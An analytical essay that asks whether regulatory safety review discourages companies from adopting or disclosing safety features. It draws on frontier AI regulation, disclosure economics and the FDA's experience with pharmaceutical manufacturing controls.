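# Does the prospect of safety review discourage developers from adopting or disclosing safety features?

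## What the question means and what would answer it

Governments review many products that could hurt people, including medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and, more recently, the most capable AI models. The review is meant to make these products safer, but it could also work against that aim, because a developer who makes a product safer has to explain the improvement to the same officials who examine the rest of the product.

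Suppose an AI company has built a new safeguard, a second model that monitors the main model's conversations and stops any that look like attempts to make a weapon. The company thinks the monitor helps and must decide what to tell a reviewer. A full description may lead to questions about how many attempts the monitor misses, and a delay while engineers answer them. It may also create a legal commitment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document saying how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Once the company includes the monitor in that document, it has to keep the monitor running or publish a reason for the change. A company that never builds the monitor avoids these questions, the delay and the commitment.

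A safety feature is any part, function, test or procedure meant to lower the chance or severity of harm from a product. The monitor counts, and so would an extra check on a drug factory's production line. Safety review is the examination of a product by a public body that can approve, delay, restrict or publicly fault it. A filing is any document about a product and its safeguards that a developer gives a regulator or must publish.

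Review uncertainty is the developer's inability to predict how long a review will take, what evidence it will require or how it will end. It differs from strictness, because a demanding review may be fairly predictable if its tests are known and its deadline is fixed. Unstated criteria may make even a lenient review hard to predict. The US government's testing of AI models had some of this problem in October 2026, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that officials had not released the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

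### What a developer can do with a new safeguard

The simplest course is to adopt the monitor and describe it in the filing. Another option is silent adoption, in which the company switches the monitor on but leaves it out of the filing, or mentions it so briefly that nobody asks about it. Users still get whatever protection the monitor gives, but the reviewer has no chance to find out that it is weaker than the company believes.

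A feature such as the monitor is uncredited when a company uses it, and perhaps describes it openly, but does not rely on it to show the regulator that the model is safe. The company's argument rests instead on older safeguards that the reviewer already understands. This need not be dishonest, but it is likely to do harm later, because the company has less reason to maintain and improve a feature that its safety argument does not need.

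Omission means not adopting a safety feature because of the review it would face. A company that drops the monitor because it is slow or expensive, or because it keeps interrupting chemistry students, has not omitted it in this sense.

Finally, a developer can stay outside review by designing or describing the product so that it does not meet the legal trigger. The trigger may be a number, as in SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or a category such as "AI". In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues give an example of the second kind from the US government. An executive order had told agencies to list their uses of AI, but Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its face scanning as AI, and the scanning did not appear on the list. This is only a parallel, because a border agency is not a developer and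 face scanning is not a safety feature, but relabelling was enough to keep a heavily used system out of a filing. The gap came to light because other researchers had already documented the scanning.

Proof that companies don't disclose safeguards does not establish that they fail to adopt them. The distinction matters because users lose all of a safeguard's protection only when a company omits it.

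### Kinds of review

How much a developer risks by filing openly depends on what the reviewer can do with the filing. There are four main arrangements.

- Approval before sale: the developer may not sell the product until a regulator agrees. The United States applies this to drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors, which are the three models that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers for licensing AI.
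- Notification: the developer must tell a public body something but need not wait for permission. California applies it to serious AI safety incidents, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would extend it to large training runs, as a step that could later become prior approval.
- Voluntary testing: the developer lets the government examine the product by agreement. This is the official form of US federal testing of frontier AI under Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
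- Compulsory publication: the developer must publish an account of its safeguards. Three US states had enacted such laws for frontier AI by August 2026, according to the advocacy group ARI.

The categories in this list overlap. Guha and colleagues note that a disclosure duty with very high costs works like a licence, and that some schemes called "registration", such as the one for pesticides, require a full evaluation before government approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) similarly criticises the federal AI framework as "voluntary" in name only. A developer deciding what to put in a filing will presumably care more about what officials can do in practice than about what the scheme is called.

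Most of the older evidence concerns approval before sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define this as the regulator's power to make a firm run tests, combined with the power to use the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They place the main cost in the tests rather than in the decision. If they are right, a developer deciding whether to mention a new feature may fear another round of experiments to show what the feature does more than an outright refusal.

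The same two powers give firms a reason to do more safety work. The regulator usually sets a higher standard for release than the firm would, so, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, firms test more than they otherwise would. Firms also want a good reputation with an agency that will judge their future products. Review could therefore keep some safety features out of products and still make products safer overall.

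### Why the evidence is hard to get

Nobody keeps a register of safeguards that companies decided not to build. Much information is missing even in drug regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power to demand it than any AI regulator. Carpenter and Ezell observe that regulators and the public generally do not see products that fail before launch, or see them less thoroughly. They also cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to carry out further studies, even though the agency knew about those studies and was waiting for them. The problem is worse at AI companies, where detailed records of internal testing may not exist.

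Companies also have reasons to blame regulators. A firm that skipped a safeguard to save money looks better if it can say the approval process ruled the safeguard out. The claim that review deters safety features also helps people who oppose a new review, whether or not they have seen it happen. Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that requiring permission before release would cause delays, uncertainty and costs that discourage experimentation. The article draws a comparison with aircraft, which it says go through federal safety reviews lasting five to nine years. Its prediction may be correct, but it provides almost no evidence that review discourages safety features, because it doesn't name one that any company gave up.

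Guha and colleagues are more specific about how the damage might happen. If each release of a model requires a lot of manual paperwork, developers will update their models more slowly, and updates often repair faults. If the law effectively requires interpretable models, developers may choose a less accurate model to comply. Both mechanisms are plausible and, unlike the general complaint about delay, give researchers something to look for, but Guha and colleagues argue only that they could occur.

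The reviewer may also be right to reject a safeguard. Losing one that does not work is no loss, and keeping it can do harm if the company relaxes its other precautions because of it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug for strep throat that went on sale in the United States in 1937. The manufacturer's control laboratory cleared the drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The first toxicity test came after reports of deaths, and it found a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died. Had the law required a filing, the company could have described its laboratory checks there, and a reviewer would have been right to give them no weight.

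A convincing case of omission needs a feature that worked, a developer who would otherwise have adopted it, and some sign that review was the reason for leaving it out. Internal documents and court findings come closest to supplying all three. An email in which a manager rejects an engineer's proposed feature to avoid reopening a review shows the motive directly, and the manager did not write it to persuade a legislature. A court can test the story against witness testimony. But such documents usually come out after an accident or a lawsuit. A handful of them can establish that omission happens, but they are weak evidence of how often.

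Comparing what developers did before and after a rule change gives better evidence of how often review discourages them. Suppose a regulator stops reviewing one kind of safety change, and companies then start making that change much faster than makers of similar products whose rules stayed the same. The cost of making the safety change is a poor explanation for the difference, unless it fell at the same time. However, the comparison cannot show whether a company had been afraid of the review or was already waiting to be reviewed.

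Regulators' own admissions rank next. An agency that concedes its process has held back improvements is usually speaking against its own interest, which is a reason to believe it. But officials who are launching a reform or asking for a larger budget gain from making the old system look bad.

Surveys and industry statements rank last as evidence because the people answering know which answer would help them and can exaggerate without penalty. The one proper use of surveys here is to measure how burdensome developers expect a review to be. Developers act on that expectation, so a mistaken belief about the regulator can suppress a safety feature just as effectively as an accurate one.

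### How far the older industries can stand in for AI

Drugs, medical devices and reactors have decades of records, while AI has only a few years. Whether the older evidence applies to AI depends partly on how similar AI is to those products. Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that let approval work for medicines. A molecule is well defined and has an identifiable company behind it. Researchers have long known how to measure common harms such as liver damage, and regulators can see that trials are taking place.

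Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. The product is hard to define, because further training, or connecting a model to other software, can change what it does and how dangerous it is. The terminology is also unsettled. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the terms used in American rules, in the EU's AI Act and in the industry are not synonyms. Uncertainty about harm is also greater. People can describe some harms but cannot put a probability on them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and there may be other harms nobody has yet imagined. Many actors are involved too, since the company that deploys a model is often not the one that trained it, and may add its own monitoring and guardrails.

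Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles to an approval system for AI are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not conclude that such a system is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and the 1906 American law gave the government no veto over new drugs.

Guha and colleagues ask whether approval would work for AI, a broader question than whether review discourages developers from adding safeguards. The differences between AI and older regulated industries could make that effect stronger or weaker. When a product has no clear boundaries, a company cannot be sure whether adding a monitor creates a new version that needs a new filing. Guha and colleagues raise this problem when they ask how large an update must be before a developer has to apply again. When no settled test exists, the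 company also cannot know what evidence about the monitor will satisfy a reviewer. Both problems suggest that drug and device cases may understate the effect in AI. But the threat in those cases was usually a veto, with months or years of lost sales, and a developer that only has to publish a document faces a much smaller threat. The older industries can show that the effect is real and what makes it stronger or weaker, but they are a poor guide to its size in AI.

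Several writers think the misfit is smaller than it looks, or that better rules could avoid it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models. This would remove much of the difficulty of deciding what counts as a new product, but it would do less about safeguards that other companies add downstream.

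*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) addresses the lack of settled tests. A safety case is a structured argument, written by the developer, that a system is acceptably safe, and the nuclear industry already uses them. The paper argues that they suit a fast-moving and poorly understood field better than precise rules do, especially since the few developers at the frontier have the resources to do the work. A company with a new monitor would not have to wait for an official test of monitors. But it would also choose which safeguards its argument relied on, so it could easily make its case without relying on the monitor.

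*Certified Safe* goes further and predicts that developers would share safety information under an approval process to win the regulator's trust. This is the opposite of the worry about omission. The proposal supports this prediction mainly by analogy with aircraft and drugs, and it admits that demonstrating safety is perhaps the most troubling problem that approval would face in AI.

The most recent and narrowest reply, Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), accepts that the FDA is an imperfect model for AI but makes an exception for cybersecurity, where a test can show fairly objectively whether a model finds and exploits a software flaw. That seems right, and it would make it easier to predict which models face review, but a company still would not know how a reviewer will judge its monitor. One success is enough to show that a model can break into a system,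 while showing that a safeguard will stop people from misusing the model requires a claim about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

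## The economics of filing, hiding or omitting a safety feature

A company that cannot predict how a reviewer will judge its new monitor still has to decide whether to file it, use it quietly or drop it. A small model shows what the decision depends on. The payoffs, compared with selling the same product without the monitor, are:

- Filing: b + r − cD − qK
- Silent adoption: b − dF
- Omission: 0

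The private benefit, b, is what the company gains from the feature, such as fewer accidents and lawsuits, minus the cost of building and running it. The reviewer may also give some credit, r, for a safer product, such as an easier path through the rest of the review. Filing adds an expected delay of D months, which costs c per month, and the reviewer forces a redesign costing K with probability q. A company that adopts the feature without filing is detected with probability d and then incurs a penalty F, which includes any damage to its standing with the regulator.

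Suppose, using invented figures, that b = 4, r = 3, c = 5, K = 20 and F = 15, all in millions of dollars, with an expected delay of 2 months, a 10% chance of redesign and a 20% chance of detection. Filing yields 4 + 3 − 10 − 2 = −5, silent adoption yields 4 − 3 = +1, and omission yields 0, so the company turns the monitor on without disclosing it. The table gives the payoffs under these values and three variations.

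| Situation | Filing | Silent adoption | Omission | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First values | −5 | +1 | 0 | Silent adoption |
| Penalty raised to 40 | −5 | −4 | 0 | Omission |
| First values, but delay cut to 0.5 months and redesign risk to 5% | +3.5 | +1 | 0 | Filing |
| First values, plus a cost of 8 for any product that shows no safeguard | −5 | −7 | −8 | Filing |

In this example, raising the penalty for concealment above 20 makes the company drop the monitor, because a 20% chance of paying the penalty then outweighs the 4 that the monitor is worth. Users lose whatever protection they had. No penalty for concealment, however large, would make the company file, since filing loses 5 regardless of the penalty.

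The developer would file if review were faster and more predictable, mostly because of the shorter delay. Cutting the delay alone would raise the payoff from filing to +2.5, while halving the redesign risk alone would leave it at −4. Regulators sometimes make such changes, and the economist Parker Rogers has measured their effects in medical devices.

In the last row, the reviewer is tougher on any product that shows no safeguard. Adopting the monitor silently doesn't help, because the reviewer can't see it. Filing is as slow and risky as before, but it is now the least bad of the three choices. A slow review can therefore increase the number of safety features if the reviewer expects to see them. This works only if the company cannot stay outside review and the product earns enough to absorb the loss. Otherwise the company may relabel the product or not launch it.

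The model also shows why a company might disclose a feature without claiming credit for it. Suppose the company mentions the monitor but rests its safety argument on older safeguards, so the reviewer asks only a week's worth of questions and demands no redesign. The company gives up the credit of 3 and loses about 1.25 to the delay, which leaves it with +2.75, more than it would get from silent adoption under the first values.

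The review can cause the company to omit the monitor only if b is positive. If b is negative, the company would drop the monitor even without a review. An outsider who knows only the length of the delay could not easily tell whether the review caused the omission.

### Why an unpredictable delay costs more than its average

The model uses only the expected delay, so a certain wait of two months gives the same result as an even chance of no wait or four months. The two are equivalent only if every month of delay costs the same. Suppose the company loses an extra 20 if it launches more than three months late, because by then its main customers will have signed yearly contracts with a rival. The certain wait still costs 10, but the uncertain one now costs either nothing or 40, an average of 20, which lowers the payoff from filing from −5 to −15. A company that knows it faces a two-month wait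 can also file two months earlier, which would not make sense if the wait might be zero.

Finance has a similar effect. A start-up with enough cash for three idle months can survive a delay that is certain to last two, but it has an even chance of running out of money if the delay is equally likely to be shorter or longer than three. It could borrow, but a lender may not be able to tell whether a long review is due to a slow official or a bad product, and will charge more interest because of that uncertainty. For a large company with twenty products under review, long and short delays tend to average out. If this is right, unpredictable review should deter small companies more than large ones, even when both face the same officials and rules.

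Uncertainty about the reviewer also gives a company a reason to wait for another company to file first. The first values could be an average over two equally likely kinds of reviewer. An easy reviewer takes half a month and forces a redesign 5% of the time, so filing is worth +3.5. A hard one takes three and a half months and forces a redesign 15% of the time, so filing is worth −13.5. The average is −5. If a rival is about to file a similar monitor and a heavy penalty rules out silent adoption, the company can leave its monitor out for now and watch. It can then file if the reviewer turns out to be easy and drop the idea if not. Waiting is therefore worth half of 3.5, or 1.75, less whatever the company loses by having no monitor in the meantime.

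Waiting can be the better choice even when filing immediately would be worthwhile. If four in five reviewers are easy, filing immediately is worth +0.1 on average, while waiting is worth up to 2.8. Economists call the difference the value of waiting, and the usual reference is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1990s work on investment. Waiting has value only if another company files first. If every company waits for a rival to test the reviewer, nobody learns anything and users go without the feature. The first to file is also at a disadvantage. The economist Ariel Stern has found that the first medical device of its kind takes longer to be approved than those that follow.

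### When companies disclose without a legal duty

In the model, the reviewer's attitude to a product that shows no safeguard is a number taken as given. A branch of economics that began around 1980 explains where such a number could come from. Its first result was optimistic, because it implied that sellers who cannot lie will reveal their product's quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or something vague, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

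When sellers can disclose the quality of their products, those with the best products do so to distinguish themselves. That lowers the average quality among those who stay silent, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games and named a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. In his main version, a salesman has several pieces of data that he can conceal but not falsify. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

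If safety review worked like this, developers would almost never adopt a safety feature silently. A reviewer who saw no figure for the monitor's failures would assume that it always failed, and the company would report the figure to correct that assumption. But safety review seldom meets the conditions for this result. Milgrom assumes that communication is free and that the buyer can detect any withholding, so the buyer must be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, up to that limit. A reviewer with two weeks to read a thousand pages is probably closer to that buyer.

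In the model, disclosure also costs cD + qK, for the delay and the risk of redesign. When disclosure is costly, everyone below some threshold of quality stays silent, a standard result that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces to papers by Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia from the early 1980s. A reviewer can no longer treat silence as proof of the worst, because a company with a decent monitor may have found filing too expensive.

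The most important objection for safety testing comes from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) and Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). In Grossman's example, the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. But investors often don't know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. Similarly, a company that has measured its monitor's failures and doesn't like the result can pass for one that hasn't measured them.

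An example shows how much this helps companies with poor results. Suppose a monitor is equally likely to catch any share of dangerous requests from 0% to 100%, and half of all companies have never measured theirs. A company that has measured its monitor discloses the result only if it is better than the reviewer would otherwise assume. The reviewer knows this, and so estimates a silent company's result by averaging over the companies that never measured, whose monitors catch 50% on average, and those hiding a poor result. That estimate is about 41%, so every company with a worse result stays silent and the reviewer credits it with 41%. If only one company in ten has never measured, the estimate drops to 24%. It reaches zero, which is Grossman's result, only when the reviewer is sure that every company has measured.

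A reviewer can get more disclosure by finding out which tests a company has run, even without seeing the results. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies the same weakness in several later models, which is that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and nobody can prove they have none. Jung and Kwon describe how concealment can come to light after outsiders learn some bad news independently. The managers then release information showing that things are less bad than people feared, which reveals that they had it all along. An AI company would be in that position if it answered a researcher's published attack with months-old test results.

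Recent theory complicates this picture but does not overturn it. In an example from *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), managers who know nothing can prove it by publicly spending a large sum, so managers with bad news can no longer pretend to be uninformed. This eliminates withholding but leaves the uninformed managers with nothing, a result a safety regulator would have little reason to seek. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that when the audience reads disclosures imperfectly, companies may disclose everything if uncertainty about their value is very low or very high, and less in between. More uncertainty therefore does not necessarily mean less disclosure, although the uncertainty in this model is about the company's value, not the conduct of a review.

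Companies may even withhold good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) point out that, among those with good news, the weakest have the most to gain from announcing it, so an announcement can make the speaker look mediocre. They tested the idea on academics' use of titles such as "Dr" in voicemail greetings and course outlines. Their argument could apply to a leading AI company that doesn't mention a basic filter because everybody already assumes it has one. In this case a duty to disclose helps the company, because the announcement no longer looks like boasting.

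All of these results depend on a sceptical audience. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of customers who assume that every product is safe raises profits and weakens the incentive to disclose. A professional reviewer should be harder to fool, which is one advantage of review over relying on customers.

### How compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

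The law can require companies to report bad results they won't volunteer, but a company can escape a duty to report what it knows by not testing its product. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models this choice. In the model, each company starts out not knowing how much harm its product will do and can pay to find out. Customers know the general odds of harm but cannot tell whether a silent company has tested.

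A simple example uses their linear demand curve with invented values. A product is equally likely to be fairly safe or fairly dangerous. The company earns 16 if customers know the product is safe, 4 if they know it is dangerous and 9 if they believe it is average. When the law requires disclosure, a company that tests earns an average of 10 before paying for the test, and a company that does not test earns 9, so a company will pay at most 1 for the test.

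Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all companies test. Companies with good results announce them, while those with bad results stay silent, as the untested companies do. Customers become suspicious of every silent company, and each earns about 7.1. A company that tests therefore earns 16 if the result is good and 7.1 if it is bad, an average of about 11.6. Without testing it would earn 7.1, so it will pay up to 4.4 for the test. The option to stay silent makes testing more attractive because a company loses less from a bad result it can hide, and an untested company earns less when customers suspect it of hiding one.

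Polinsky and Shavell find that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and they could not find a simple rule for telling which. Compulsory disclosure gives customers better information about every test and spares untested companies from unfair suspicion. Voluntary disclosure leads to more tests, and so to more good news that customers can act on. With the figures above, the test would be worth 2 to society if customers could act on the result and buy at cost, so compulsory disclosure gives companies too little reason to test and voluntary disclosure gives them too much.

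The answer also depends on who pays for accidents. Under strict liability, a company compensates victims however careful it was, so customers need not worry about risk and the disclosure rule makes no difference. The original problem returns under negligence, because a company then pays only if it was careless.

This argument is about tests, so it applies to safeguards only indirectly. The company may still build the monitor, but it has less reason to measure how many attempts get past it, and the monitor will be hard to improve without those measurements. A reviewer who can order tests largely removes the problem. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would do no damage if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with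 a heavier one, and require no durability test for the brake cables. A law that compels publication without saying what companies must test is more prone to this problem than one that requires approval before sale.

### Approval when companies choose what to submit

Even a regulator with a veto reviews only what companies choose to submit. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) centres its model on that choice. Carpenter later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*.

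In the model, a company knows somewhat more than the regulator about its product's quality. It can run up to two experiments with public results, and before each one it can instead submit the product or withdraw it. Experiments and submissions cost money. The regulator also wants good products on the market but applies a higher standard than the company does. A strong product meets that standard after one successful experiment, while a weak one needs two.

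Companies with strong products and a good first result tend to submit early, while those with weaker ones either keep experimenting or give up. The regulator can't fully tell the two groups apart, so it sometimes rejects products it would have wanted and approves some it would not. An expensive submission makes a product more credible, since the company would not have paid to submit a hopeless one. The regulator then approves more readily and wrongly approves more products. Carpenter and Ting found support in FDA data for one of the model's odder predictions, that under some conditions the agency approves fewer bad drugs from large companies than from small ones.

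Of the 16,723 drugs in Carpenter and Ting's data that had entered human testing and had reliable records, companies eventually submitted 2,789 to the FDA, or about one in six. Most of the rest presumably did not work or were not worth selling, so the figure doesn't measure deterrence, but any count based on submissions misses most of the companies' decisions. In Carpenter and Ting's basic model, no company abandons a product that the regulator would have approved, but they note that this could happen if the model allowed more rounds of experiments. A company might similarly abandon a useful monitor after one disappointing test.

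*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) comes closer to addressing review uncertainty because it examines what happens when a regulator cannot commit to a standard. In its model, a company pays for research and publishes results as they arrive, and both sides update their estimate of the chance that the product is good. The company stops when the estimate is high enough for approval or so low that further research isn't worth the money.

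If the regulator had to decide immediately, it would approve a product once the expected gain from a good product matched the expected loss from a bad one. When a bad product does three times as much harm as a good one does good, that point is 75% confidence that the product is good. But a regulator that can always ask for more research has little reason to stop there, because the company pays for it, so the regulator holds out for greater confidence. The company anticipates longer and more expensive research, so it gives up sooner when early results are poor, and abandons some good products as a result.

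Henry and Ottaviani show that a regulator and a company are both better off if the regulator can commit in advance to a lower standard than it would otherwise insist on. The regulator is a little less certain about the products it approves, but the company keeps researching for longer. They suggest that US drug law moved in this direction. A 1938 law let the FDA demand more evidence, and amendments in 1962 let it set standards before research began.

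The company in the model predicts exactly how much more the regulator will ask for, but the lack of a firm promise still deters it. Real companies lack that promise too, and they also have to guess at the standard. Guidance, a regulator's published statement of what evidence it expects, can help with both problems, but it is usually not legally binding, so a company has to judge whether officials will follow it.

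Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator that counts the company's research costs may sometimes prefer a stricter published standard to an easier one, because it discourages long trials of unpromising products. They also find that when research is expensive enough, society may do best by letting the company decide when to stop its research and ask for a final answer, even though more bad products then reach the market.

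### The ratchet effect and liability for unusual safeguards

Filing may burden a company even after the review ends if the regulator treats whatever the company discloses as the new minimum. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and the standard example is the Soviet factory manager who held back output because planners would base next year's target on this year's result. A company that files its monitor may be unable to switch it off later, even if the monitor proves expensive or a better safeguard appears. Enforceable AI frameworks give a version of this ratchet legal force.

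In the model, the ratchet effect further reduces the payoff from filing but not from the other options. Under the faster review, filing was worth +3.5 and silent adoption +1, so an expected burden of more than 2.5 would lead the company to go back to adopting the monitor without filing. The company would omit the monitor only if something else had already made silent adoption too risky. The ratchet effect therefore discourages disclosure directly and adoption only indirectly. It can also encourage filing, since a company whose monitor is cheap to run may welcome the regulator imposing the same requirement on rivals who would find it expensive.

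Courts can have a similar effect without any filing. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, observe that American courts presume a defendant negligent if it departs from the safety customs of its industry. Once enough companies use a monitor for it to become customary, a company without one would be presumed negligent. But the rule also puts the first company to try something new at a disadvantage. Parchomovsky and Stein imagine a doctor who invents a way of stabilising accident victims that injures 2% of them, while the customary method injures 5%. Out of 1,000 patients, the new method injures 20, and the doctor may have to compensate all 20. The customary method injures 50, but doctors who use it may successfully defend every case because they followed custom.

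They propose that courts either stop favouring custom and simply compare costs and benefits, or give worthwhile innovations the same protection as custom. They say the current rules slow innovation but do not stop it. Their example depends on the new method replacing the old one. A company that adds a monitor to its usual safeguards hasn't departed from custom and should have less to fear. The problem is more serious for a safeguard that makes an older one unnecessary, which is often how safety technology improves.

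Evidence from medical devices suggests that liability can also improve safety. The Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* reports that lawsuits substantially slow the introduction of new devices. But devices introduced after a lawsuit are associated with fewer and less severe injuries and malfunctions than earlier ones, and the sued companies appear to put more of their resources into safety technology. The lawyer Ketan Ramakrishnan expects negligence law to play a large part in governing AI development as long as advance regulation stays weak. If AI companies respond as device makers did, the fear of lawsuits may delay their products but give them more reason to build a monitor.

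## Drugs: factory monitoring, new ingredients and exploratory safety data

The FDA must approve how a medicine is made as well as the medicine itself, so a company that wants to improve its factory may have to go back to the agency even if the drug stays chemically the same. In 2001 senior FDA officials began to say publicly that their own oversight might be slowing the adoption of better quality controls, and the agency has been trying to undo that effect ever since. Separately, it has tried to get companies to share experimental safety data by promising not to hold the results against them.

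### What a final test misses

Manufacturers produce most tablets in batches. One machine blends the active drug with inactive powders, another presses the blend into tablets, and a laboratory tests a small sample while the rest of the batch waits. In *CDER aims to improve drug manufacturing*, a newsletter article from the FDA's drug centre, Clarke (2002) reported that making and releasing a batch took 60 to 90 days on average, and much longer if something went wrong.

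Process analytical technology, or PAT, moves measurement onto the production line. Laser or infrared sensors scan the mixture during processing, and a computer model uses the signals to estimate what the mixture contains and how evenly its ingredients are spread. Operators can then correct a fault before it reaches the finished tablets.

According to FDA's *PAT* (2004), the guidance that set out the agency's policy on the technology, most processes ran for a fixed time, such as blending for ten minutes. Two deliveries of powder can pass the official checks for chemical identity and purity but differ in particle size or shape, so ten minutes may be enough for one and too short for the other. A sensor lets the operator stop when the blend is even.

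Later laboratory testing may miss a badly mixed batch. Ajaz Hussain, who led the FDA's PAT work, gives figures in *PAT Guidance* (2004) for a test that examines 30 units and rejects the batch if any fails. A batch with 7.5% defective units has about a 10% chance of passing, while one with only 0.4% defective units has a slightly higher than 10% chance of failing.

PAT is only partly a safety feature. The FDA expected it to improve quality, but also to shorten production, reduce scrap and save energy. The agency maintained throughout that American drugs were already good, and nobody seems to have estimated how many patients were harmed because factories lacked PAT. The most likely benefit to patients is indirect. Clarke reports that Janet Woodcock, then head of the drug centre, saw a rising trend of recalls, interrupted production and essential drugs becoming unavailable. Better factory control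 might prevent these problems.

### How a filing freezes a factory

The FDA made its best-known admission on the subject in its 2004 guidance, where it wrote that the industry had generally been hesitant to bring innovative systems into its factories, and that companies often cited "regulatory uncertainty" as a reason. The admission is limited, because the FDA was reporting what companies said and suggested that the uncertainty might come from a perception that the system was rigid. It also mentioned scientific and technical reasons, without listing them. But it conceded that companies and officials treated many manufacturing procedures as frozen, and that many changes required a filing.

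FDA's *Innovation and Continuous Improvement in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2004), a white paper from the team behind the guidance, explains why manufacturing processes tend to stay fixed after approval. A company applies for approval when it has little experience of making the drug at full scale, and its application may describe little more than how it made one test batch. After approval, those conditions become commitments, and operators have to reproduce them every time. Reviewers have too little data to know which settings matter, so they generally want to be told about any change and in many cases to approve it first. The white paper describes the resulting attitude in the factory as "the product is approved and validated - do not change."

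A company could avoid being stuck with its original process settings by learning enough about the process to show that a change was harmless. It learns most of this by measuring the process and trying small variations, but it has little reason to do so if it expects to keep the same settings regardless.

FDA's *Report on the Workshop "A Drug Quality System for the 21st Century"* (2003) states more directly that companies gave up improvements. The FDA held the workshop in April 2003 with the Product Quality Research Institute, which brings together regulators, companies and academics. According to the report, a company learns things about its process in the first year of commercial production that it could not have learned before then, including how to control it better. It is reluctant to file several changes together because it would need significant studies or justification to support them.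 The report says the result is that "industry usually opts to forego many of the improvements."

That is omission in the strict sense, since the companies identified the improvements from their own experience and dropped them because of the filing. However, the report names no drug, company or improvement, and it gives no figure for "many". Industry people helped to write it, and it argues for letting companies combine several changes in one filing, which industry wanted, so I can't treat it as a regulator's admission.

 

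It reads more like an industry complaint that the FDA was willing to publish.

According to the same report, companies knew a great deal about their products but gave the FDA only what it asked for, and the agency might not have known what else to request. Officials who had not seen how well a company understood its process had no basis for relaxing the rules, and as long as the rules stayed inflexible, companies saw little point in volunteering more.

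### Why companies were afraid to measure more

A sensor can examine thousands of tablets where a laboratory examines 30, but under the official test this advantage seemed likely to make good batches fail. The test comes from the US Pharmacopeia (USP), a private organisation whose quality standards have legal force. One of its conditions was that every tablet in the sample had to contain between 75% and 125% of the intended dose, and a larger sample was more likely to include a tablet outside that range.

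Woodcock calculated in 2002 how many tablets in a batch of a million would fall outside those limits, and *The Process Analytical Technology Initiative* (Hussain, 2004) reproduces the results. If the average dose is exactly right and the standard deviation is 7.8%, about 1,350 tablets fall outside. If the company tightens its process to a standard deviation of 6%, about 30 do. The table uses those figures to calculate the chance of finding at least one tablet outside the limits.

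| Tablets measured | Looser process (1,350 bad per million) | Tighter process (30 bad per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 3% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

With the looser process, a company that tests 30 tablets will sell the batch 96 times out of 100. If it measures 1,000 tablets from the same batch and one bad tablet is enough for rejection, it will usually have to discard the batch. The FDA white paper says this risk discouraged companies from taking larger samples to find out where their variation came from. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar problem, in which a duty to act on bad news makes a company less willing to look for it.

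Hussain answered that PAT would let companies build better processes, so they would have less to fear from measurement. The table supports this only partly. The tighter process does well with a sample of 1,000, but even it is almost certain to fail if a sensor measures 100,000 tablets and the limit of zero still applies. Companies needed a clear statement that the rule for 30 tablets did not extend to 100,000. Hussain thought it was a misperception that PAT was incompatible with the USP's standards, and asked the USP to correct it. Until somebody with authority did so, a cautious quality manager had good reason to leave the sensor out.

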